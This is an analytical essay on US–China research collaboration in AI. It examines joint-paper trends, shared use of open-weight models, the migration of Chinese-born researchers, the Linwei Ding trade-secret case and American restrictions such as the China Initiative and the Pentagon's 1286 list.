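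According to ASPI, American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in only slightly more than a quarter by the end of the period. The United States is still China's largest research partner, but Chinese researchers have strengthened their ties with countries such as Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

ASPI attributes the decline to security policies that the United States adopted around the time of the peak. The pandemic began only months later, so the timing alone cannot settle the cause. An analysis described in Scientific American's *Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* found that China's overall international collaboration declined after the pandemic because partnerships with the United States fell. Closed borders should have hurt research with Europe too, but according to the Clarivate report, China's links with the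 European Union grew stronger. Something specific to the American–Chinese relationship must have contributed, which could include decisions in Beijing as well as in Washington.

The trend also varies within AI. In Li and colleagues' conference data for 2020–2024, American–Chinese work made up about 12.4 percent of international collaboration overall but only about 8 percent in machine learning, less than the figures for Britain and Germany. This fits the small share at NeurIPS. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the two countries reduced international collaboration. But they also found that the share of coauthor pairs working in different countries peaked in 2010–2014 in most subfields, so political tension after 2018 might have continued that decline but cannot have started it.

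The evidence for decoupling in AI after 2021 is thinner than confident claims about it suggest. Zhang's team found a split in the network, but Knight's counts for 2024 and 2025 are nearly equal. A network can split into two clusters that still have thousands of links between them.

### Do joint papers have more impact?

If joint research is better than what each country does alone, both governments have a reason to protect it. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) reaches the conclusion in its title using matching, which compares each joint paper with others that resemble it in measurable ways. This is much better than comparing simple averages, which might only reflect, for example, that joint papers are more common in popular subjects.

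Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. Working across twelve time zones is inconvenient, so researchers may do it mainly for their most promising ideas. The best scientists also find foreign partners more easily. Finally, a joint paper has readers in two national networks, and members of each are more likely to cite people they know. It could therefore collect more citations without being better science. The study is much stronger evidence that joint papers are influential than that collaboration made them influential.

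Even if collaboration improves the work, this has not been enough to keep the two countries close. The benefit goes to science as a whole and takes years to arrive, while an official who approves a project may be blamed at once if a secret later leaks from it.

### Using each other's models

Researchers can also depend on each other's work without writing a paper together. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 published since 2023 whose authors had used a language model in their research. This count excludes articles whose authors only mentioned a model or used one to help with the writing.

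Many of these papers compare several families of models. In the first half of 2026, 62.1 percent of such papers included Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 64.6 percent included OpenAI's GPT models. Llama, from the American company Meta, appeared in 41.3 percent, down from 58.7 percent in 2024. Researchers in each country use the other's models. Knight found Llama in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2025, three-quarters of the number of joint papers.

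National preferences are much clearer when researchers use only one family of models. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that in 2026 a paper from a Chinese institution had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model. For a paper with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2 percent, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. These estimates are uncertain because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen.

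Shared use of Qwen or Llama carries knowledge between the two countries, but it isn't a transnational tie. Downloading a model doesn't put researchers in contact with each other, so it doesn't produce relationships that a policy channel could be built on. Shared use may still outlast coauthorship. A company can cut off foreign customers who use its model over the internet, and a government can order it to, but neither can easily take back a model that thousands of researchers have already downloaded, though they could stop the release of the next one.

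### What a joint paper does not record

The totals don't show whether researchers share the aims that the optimistic prediction requires, because two people can write a paper on image recognition without discussing what AI might do to the world. A count of joint papers on AI safety would be more relevant, but the usual categories don't single those papers out. Li and colleagues divide their papers into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search. Praas and colleagues include a slightly more relevant category, "explainable AI", which they associate with transparency and safety, but Europe is the region that specializes in it.

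Safety papers would also be hard to define. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says that institutions have been replacing "safety" with "security" in their names, and argues that this changes the implication from a shared danger to an advantage over rivals. Researchers who adopt the new word may describe the same experiment differently from one year to the next, so a search for "safety" would miss some of their work. Even an accurate count would show only who did research together. Some experts who have never written a paper together may still discuss risk regularly, as most Pugwash participants did.

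Bibliographic databases record where authors work, not where they come from, so one person with posts in Beijing and Boston can produce a "joint" paper alone. Company papers are also hard to classify. Microsoft Research Asia, which Li and colleagues list among the main industrial partners in AI research, is American-owned but has its headquarters in Beijing. A paper that its staff write with Tsinghua University is joint by ownership but entirely Chinese by address.

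The most important omission from counts of joint papers is probably the Chinese-born researcher who works for an American laboratory and publishes with American colleagues. Those papers count as purely American, even if the researcher talks to former classmates in Beijing every week. In Dunivin's sample of about 48,000 papers that used one family of models, 11.5 percent had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no visible affiliation in China. Names are a poor guide to birthplace, since some of these authors' families may have left China generations ago. But the figure suggests that counts of joint papers miss many personal ties between the two countries.

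## Chinese-born researchers in American AI laboratories

Many researchers in American AI laboratories grew up and earned their first degree in China, then moved to the United States for a doctorate or a job. The Soviet Union never had a comparable group inside American laboratories, and quotas limited even US-Soviet student exchanges. The closest precedent is Qian Xuesen's generation of Chinese scientists.

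When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named eleven researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all eleven were immigrants and seven were born in China. The share can be much lower elsewhere. The Economist found that about 15 percent of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from China, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*.

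Employees know which experiments failed and what the company plans to build next, so both predictions about dense ties should apply more strongly to them than to people who only write papers together.

### A hundred researchers, six years later

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used data from a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, an American research organization, to trace the careers of one group. The institute's researchers had randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up the 675 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. They counted people as *Chinese-origin* if their first degree came from a university in China, which is a rough guide to birthplace but doesn't indicate citizenship.

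Exactly 100 of the 675 were Chinese-origin researchers who studied or worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or holding postdoctoral posts.

A loss of 13 in six years is a little over 2 percent a year, close to the earlier norm. The New York Times cites a Georgetown University study in which nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. The pandemic, visa problems and a series of prosecutions seem to have driven away few already established researchers.

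With only 100 people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The range should be slightly wider, because coauthors of the same paper may make similar choices. The study also defined American institutions by their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count as staying at an American institution without living in the United States.

### Which way people move

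For a larger study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace the education and employers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. They kept the Paulson Institute's definition of origin, which allows comparison over time.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
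| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures are from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the others are from the Carnegie Endowment. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 percent for American institutions and 28 percent for Chinese ones, so differences of a few points mean little.

Chinese-origin researchers working outside China have remained a fairly steady share of all authors, so the last row does not quite mean that Chinese researchers have stopped leaving. In that row, 57 percent of authors are of Chinese origin and 31 percent of those work abroad, which makes them about 18 percent of all authors (0.57 × 0.31). The same calculation gives about 18 percent for 2019 and 20 percent for 2022. The conference accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number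 of these researchers must have grown a great deal.

The share of all authors who worked in the United States fell, so Chinese-origin researchers' share of the American research workforce has risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, even though a smaller proportion of Chinese graduates went abroad.

The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) published the study's best-known number in October 2026. The United States had 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The imbalance is partly because China trains more researchers. It produced 57 percent of the authors and the United States 13 percent, so more than four times as many Chinese-origin authors could have moved. After adjusting for this, a Chinese-origin author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin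 author was to work in China.

The ratio in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* compares where people were in 2025 with where they took their first degree, although the wording suggests 30 arrivals for every departure. A Chinese researcher who returns to Beijing after ten years in California counts the same as one who never left, so the ratio does not measure how many researchers return.

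The 2025 data also doesn't show when anyone moved. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, an account of the Times article, quotes the sociologist Yingyi Ma, who points out that most of these researchers decided to come years ago. The data may therefore reflect very little of the effect of recent visa restrictions and funding cuts.

### Fewer newcomers, more returnees

Changes should show up first among younger researchers. The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, which VnEconomy also reports, found that the share of Chinese researchers who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. The Business Times' *归国者* (2026), a Chinese-language article about returnees, adds that the share of those with graduate degrees from abroad who returned to China rose from 12 to 28 percent.

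That rate is higher than the ten returnees among Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred, but the two studies cover different people. The hundred were at American institutions by 2019. The Economist's figure includes people who finished their studies abroad more recently and were choosing a first job when Chinese companies had more to offer. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas, quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, similarly guessed that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them go back.

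The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules, but its data cannot separate the two. The investor Kevin Xu, quoted in Báo Mới, thinks a job at the Chinese company DeepSeek now carries about as much prestige as one at OpenAI. If he is right, many students would stay home even with easy access to visas. But China was still the second-largest source of international students in the United States in 2024–25, according to CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*.

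Through this exchange, the United States gains the daily work of many researchers whose schooling China paid for. Far fewer return to China, but those who do often take senior positions. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities.

Yang Zhilin was one of the ten. He graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, a company in China that makes the Kimi models. Americans have benefited from his return too, since Moonshot publishes its models and many American start-ups build on them.

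More recent returnees have held senior posts in American companies. Wu Yonghui, who was a vice president of research at Google and helped develop its Gemini models, now leads research at ByteDance's AI division. Zhou Hao, who led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba. Chinese companies actively recruit such researchers. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that a Beijing headhunter quickly booked a trip to Meta's home town when the company announced in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff.

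Returning researchers are not allowed to take an employer's files, but they inevitably keep their understanding of how a large laboratory chooses its experiments, which is not theft. Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, thought this kind of knowledge mattered more to China than particular secrets. Li Yaqi, who studies AI governance in Singapore, worries about losing it, and told CNA that "what stops moving is the tacit layer" when travel becomes difficult.

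### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI company by a Chinese-born employee is Linwei Ding's. He came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models.

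Reports of how much he took vary because they use different measures. The 2025 indictment mentioned more than 1,000 files, and prosecutors presented over 2,000 pages at the trial. The government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

A Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer while he was copying files. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company, and that an intern used his identification card to make it seem that he was at the office while he was in China looking for investors.

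In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He stole the secrets for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, The Indian Express reported in *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

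On 20 August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Both crimes involve taking a trade secret, but espionage also requires that the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this in Ding's case.

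In late 2023, Ding applied to a Shanghai government program for overseas experts and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. But the judge had to decide what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023, so the timing of the application may have been part of the problem.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". In August, however, he had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

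Ding is appealing his conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up program that it accused of financing Ding's company. MiraclePlus denies investing in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

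Ding stole trade secrets and tried to profit from them in China. No court has upheld a finding that he meant to help the Chinese government. The distinction may not matter much to Google, but it matters to other Chinese-born employees, because stealing for Beijing would make them look suspicious too, while companies see theft for profit among staff of every nationality.

### Suspicion and company security

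Metz and Tan report that many people in Silicon Valley fear that Chinese nationals will steal secrets and pass them to Beijing. They consider the fear reasonable and mention a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. Because the hacker was an intruder rather than an employee, the breach is a reason for better security in general but provides little evidence about Chinese-born staff.

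There is better evidence that Chinese researchers feel they are under suspicion. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Several engineers and researchers told Sheehan or Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew.

Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that nobody knows how many of these researchers steal secrets. He argues that Chinese-origin researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that thefts could hardly harm the United States as much as that work benefits it. This is a persuasive argument against excluding them all, because exclusion would lose all their work to prevent some of the thefts, but it would fail as an argument against security measures, since a company can keep its researchers and still guard its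 files. The value of research is also hard to compare with that of a secret, because one stolen design might be worth more than many papers.

Vetting people, whether before or after they are hired, works badly when thieves are rare. Suppose a company employs 1,000 Chinese-born researchers, one of whom is a thief, and its checks catch 90 percent of thieves but wrongly flag 5 percent of honest people. The checks would flag about 50 honest researchers and probably the thief. The company would then have to investigate all of them, and some of the honest ones might leave.

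A check at hiring would probably have missed Ding, because he joined Google three years before he began copying files. *Compartmentalization*, which gives employees access only to what they need for their work, doesn't require a company to guess who is disloyal. But it slows research, since people can't learn from projects they aren't allowed to see.

There is little public evidence on how American laboratories use either method. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei Asia of a rumor that staff in the Beijing laboratories of companies such as Microsoft can't use the same cloud services as colleagues in the United States. The student thought that, if the rumor was true, joining a Chinese company made more sense. A better-documented example is MiroMind, an AI company whose Chinese backer, Chen Tianqiao, separated its Chinese and global businesses and banned them from sharing code. The Business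 Times links this to pressure from regulators in Beijing.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its services to businesses mostly owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those businesses operate. The rule does not restrict Anthropic's own Chinese-born staff.

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in the autumn of 2025. (Another researcher of the same name moved from OpenAI to Tencent.) In a blog post, Yao said he had left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote. He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with the statements, but he saw no way to stay.

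Yao's resignation shows that a company can lose a researcher over its public statements about China, even if it accuses no one of wrongdoing. But those statements were only part of the reason he gave, and one case can't show how common his reaction is.

### Do they connect the two countries on AI risk?

Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories seem well placed to carry ideas about AI risk between the two countries. They speak English and Chinese, know how frontier models are made and often have former classmates in Chinese companies. Li told CNA that the movement of researchers "kept each side legible to the other". She was describing the relationship in general, and researchers can understand the other side without discussing restraint with it.

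There is little evidence that Chinese-born AI researchers help American colleagues make contacts in China, as the physicist T. D. Lee did for Panofsky. None of the researchers quoted by Nikkei Asia or by Metz and Tan mentions discussing AI risk with people in China. They talk about visas, careers and whether they feel welcome. But the reporters may not have asked about anything else, and researchers who do discuss AI risk with people in China have good reasons not to tell a newspaper.

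Some of those reasons apply to any contact with China. Metz and Tan found that Chinese researchers are wary of leaving the United States in case officials don't let them back in, which discourages them from attending a meeting in Beijing. Researchers may also prefer not to have messages from Chinese laboratories on their phones, which customs officers might search. For company employees, a useful conversation about the dangers of a new model could easily touch on confidential details. The 40 professors in Sheehan and Zhuang's group can probably talk more freely than the 41 company employees, though the professors know less about unreleased models.

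Returnees could also link American and Chinese researchers, since several now run research at the companies whose restraint would matter most. But time in America does not make someone an advocate of restraint. Zhu Song-Chun returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States and now heads a Beijing institute for artificial general intelligence. He once wept in public over a documentary about Qian Xuesen, according to The Business Times, and he has urged China to give the technology the same strategic importance it once gave its nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

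## The China Initiative and later American restrictions

On 1 November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department program to stop Chinese economic espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) quotes Sessions warning of threats to "universities and research institutions" as well as to defense and intelligence targets.

The Department of Justice never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* compiled their own list. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with 148 defendants. The government had won convictions or guilty pleas against only 40 of the defendants, often on lesser charges, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021).

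The 27 percent conviction rate that critics cite as a sign of failure is misleading because it includes 95 defendants who still faced charges. Prosecutors could not pursue 71 of them because they were in unknown locations or beyond extradition. Another 13 defendants' cases had presumably ended in dismissal or acquittal, so the government had convicted 40 of the 53 defendants whose cases were over, or about three-quarters. Its record against university researchers was much worse.

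### From espionage to grant forms

Federal agencies ask scientists who apply for grants to list their other jobs and sources of funding. If a scientist left out a Chinese job or funding source, prosecutors could charge fraud or false statements without proving that any secret had left the country. By late 2021 the Justice Department had shifted from espionage to such "research integrity" cases, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025).

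Nineteen of the 77 cases involved scientists suspected of joining the Thousand Talents Plan, through which the Chinese government recruits researchers working abroad. Prosecutors accused fourteen of these scientists of hiding ties to China, but none of the fourteen of transferring American intellectual property there. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said disclosure cases were numerous because espionage takes longer to investigate. If so, the mix of cases reflects what prosecutors could prove quickly and is weak evidence of how much espionage there was.

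Lelling's office brought the best-known of the failed cases. On 14 January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a specialist in nanoscale heat transfer and former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors alleged that he had concealed Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy, which funded his research. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the department's rules had not required him to report those affiliations. The prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain the charges, and a judge dismissed them on 20 January 2022, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Chen has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

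Other cases failed for other reasons. In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped charges against five visiting scientists whom it had accused of hiding military service on their visa applications. Law360's *'Overheated'* describes litigation documents showing that some people in the FBI had doubted whether the prosecutions were wise.

### The government's case

Defenders of the program argue that an omission on a form can matter because an agency that doesn't know about a second job can't tell whether a Chinese university is paying for the same work or has a claim to the results. The Justice Department argued that academics who hid such work were deliberately exploiting their employers and the agencies that funded them.

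Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is their strongest academic example. Ambrose, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that Wuhan University of Technology had recruited him to set up a laboratory. According to prosecutors, his Thousand Talents contract offered up to $50,000 a month. Lieber told federal investigators that he had not joined the program. In December 2021, a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offenses.

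Prosecutors also proved real thefts. You Xiaorong, a chemist, stole formulas for coating the inside of drink cans and sought a Thousand Talents award to support a company in China. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, conspired to steal aircraft-engine technology. He had invited a GE Aviation engineer to lecture at a university in Nanjing, which shows that intelligence officers do use scientific exchange as cover. But Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, before the Initiative began, and his conduct was very different from submitting an incomplete grant application.

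Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) quotes the analyst Emily Weinstein, who wanted the Justice Department to treat research integrity and espionage separately. Under that approach, the department could still have prosecuted Lieber without implying that he was a spy.

The department closed the program on 23 February 2022, after a review that Michigan Public (2022) says took months. Announcing the decision in his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions. But according to WorldECR (2022), he conceded that grouping them under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China. He also promised to remain "relentless" against Chinese threats. A year later, Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative’s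 “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* concluded that the department had refocused its work rather than stopped it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, ran its own investigations. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the NIH had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the disclosed cases involved China. Some universities fired scientists who had been investigated. A later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to the commentary *Pandora's Box*.

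### Fear among Chinese-origin faculty

Prosecutors charged only about two dozen academics, but many more were afraid. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 percent worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would make them suspects.

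The survey is less reliable than its size suggests. Xie's team conducted it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which Chinese-American scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest, and people with strong feelings about the Initiative were probably more likely to answer. The researchers warn that their figures may exaggerate its impact. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent mentioned government investigations and 65 percent mentioned anti-Asian violence.

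Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues also used authors' affiliations to track scientists who moved back to China. The yearly number of returning junior scientists was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level in most fields by 2021. This movement began before the Initiative, which may have accelerated it.

### Measuring the damage

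To estimate what the restrictions did to research, several teams compared scientists who had Chinese collaborators with similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (after − before, with Chinese ties) − (after − before, with other foreign ties)

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign coauthors came only from other countries. Citations fell in both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, so citations for scientists with Chinese ties fell about 9 percent relative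 to the other group.

After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, the team estimated a 10.5 percent loss in citations. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. The number of biomedical papers fell by only about 2 percent. The papers may have become worse, or other scientists may have become reluctant to cite them, but it is not possible to tell which from the data.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied American scientists in many fields who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues. After 2018 these scientists received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than a matched group. The faculty survey suggests that many of them may have stopped applying, so the gap doesn't show that agencies rejected their applications. By the end of 2021, 8 percent had stopped publishing, compared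 with 5 percent of the matched group. Some of the others changed subject, which reduced their loss of funding except in the most sensitive fields.

The work of scientists in China also suffered. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by about 6 percent and its papers in leading journals by about 9 percent, relative to the second group. Researchers in the first group soon found new coauthors outside the United States, but these were on average less accomplished. The losses were greatest for the most cited researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

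*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found little or no loss of productivity among Chinese researchers who had relied on American science. This is compatible with the Aghion team's result, because Aghion's team studied researchers with American coauthors, while Flynn's studied researchers who cited American papers. Chinese scientists who lose an American collaborator can still read American research.

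Flynn and colleagues also used online CVs to study doctoral students who started between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and those who did enter were 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Researchers in China cited American work less often, but Americans cited Chinese work as often as before.

Many of these changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative and most other formal restrictions. They also affected people whom investigators had little reason to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists without professional ties to China. Chinese applications and enrollments fell more in Republican-leaning states. The researchers conclude that perceived hostility drove people away more than any particular rule did.

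It is hard to separate the Initiative's effect from that of the other restrictions. Jia and colleagues attribute their results to the NIH investigations, but the Initiative began only ten weeks after the NIH's letter, and Aghion and colleagues treat all the restrictions of 2018 as a single shock. The comparisons are good evidence that worsening American–Chinese relations harmed scientists with ties to both countries, but they cannot show how much harm dropping any one program would have prevented.

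A randomized experiment comes closest to isolating a single cause, though it measures opinions about a hypothetical project. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes how Alexander Furnas and colleagues showed 7,154 American scientists a research proposal that had supposedly passed peer review. The versions differed only in whether the foreign partner was in Germany or China. Forty-eight percent of the scientists would fund the German version without conditions, while 30 percent would fund the Chinese one. Among 1,249 officials and foreign policy specialists, the figures were 68 and 28 percent.

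None of this research isolates AI. The NIH study covers only life scientists, and Flynn's team reports its main results for science and engineering as a whole. The other studies use categories somewhat closer to AI.

| Source | Closest category to AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Engineering and computer science faculty | More likely than others to consider avoiding federal grants |
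| Li and colleagues | Engineering and computing | One of two areas where scientists most often stopped publishing |
| Aghion and colleagues | Computer science, one of 16 fields | Largest losses in other fields, including materials science and chemistry |
| Stanford SCCEI | Robotics | Similar gap between Germany and China as in three other fields |

AI researchers may have suffered less from the loss of federal grants, because many work for companies, but their fears sound much the same. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

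### Students and visas

In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some sensitive fields. In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. President Biden kept the proclamation in force.

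The rule depends on where applicants have studied or worked, so it can exclude someone whose own research has no military use. It is also a poor test of loyalty, since a graduate of a military-linked university may not want to help the military.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. Two weeks later, President Trump said that Chinese students could keep coming as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. A trade deal would not reduce any security risk the students posed, so the reversal suggests that the administration was using visas to bargain.

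Even prospective students who never lost a visa had good reason to be wary. A computer scientist at a large public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Better opportunities in China probably also contributed to the shortage.

### The Pentagon's list

Congress has considered much broader limits on joint research. In September 2025 the House passed a defense bill that included the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with certain Chinese institutions. Universities objected, and negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

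A narrower restriction had already taken effect. Section 1286 of the defense act for 2019 requires the Pentagon to keep a list of foreign institutions involved in what it calls problematic activities. According to Kharon, a sanctions analysis company, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research (work that scientists normally publish openly) involving a listed institution since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025.

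On 23 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published a new version of the 1286 list. It covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them Chinese, whose activities the department said made the misuse of American-funded research more likely. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) shows that the June 2025 additions included several quantum research centers. The 2026 version added Shandong University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University, all major civilian universities.

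On 29 July, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in the article objected that the Pentagon's Section 1286 list now reaches well beyond universities traditionally associated with defense. Wiley's *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286 List* (2026) reports that Nikakhtar, an American lawyer, thinks governments typically use such powers first against a narrow set of targets they can easily justify, then expand their use.

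The ban covers only Pentagon money, but universities have reason to apply it more widely. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reports the department's warning that working with a listed institution could hurt a university's chances of future federal funding. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting or continuing formal or informal collaborations.

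The word "informal" could matter a great deal for AI safety. A cautious researcher might think it covers a private conversation about the dangers of a new model that involves no grant or joint paper. A rule about working ties could then discourage conversations that might grow into a policy channel, even if nobody in government intended this.

### Density, rivalry or theft?

Joint research grew for decades, and the main restrictions began in 2018, close to its peak. This timing fits the pessimistic prediction, but China's rise would explain it just as well. Dense ties alone are clearly not enough to bring on restrictions, because the United States also has many joint projects with Germany and Britain and has never started a comparable campaign against their scientists.

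Particular thefts don't explain the pattern well either. In the You and Xu cases, the targets were companies, while many of the restrictions fell on universities. The Cox Report's allegations about nuclear warheads were far more serious, yet they led to much narrower restrictions than those imposed after 2018, which covered much of science. By then China was a much stronger rival, and there were many more ties to restrict.

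Comparing fields could help separate these two explanations, and Jia and colleagues provide the best available data. With each additional 4 percentage points in a field's share of American–Chinese papers, scientists with Chinese ties lost about 6 percentage points more of their citations. This matches the pessimistic prediction, but it measures damage, not how strictly the government acted. Even if officials treated every field alike, scientists in fields with more joint work would have more to lose.

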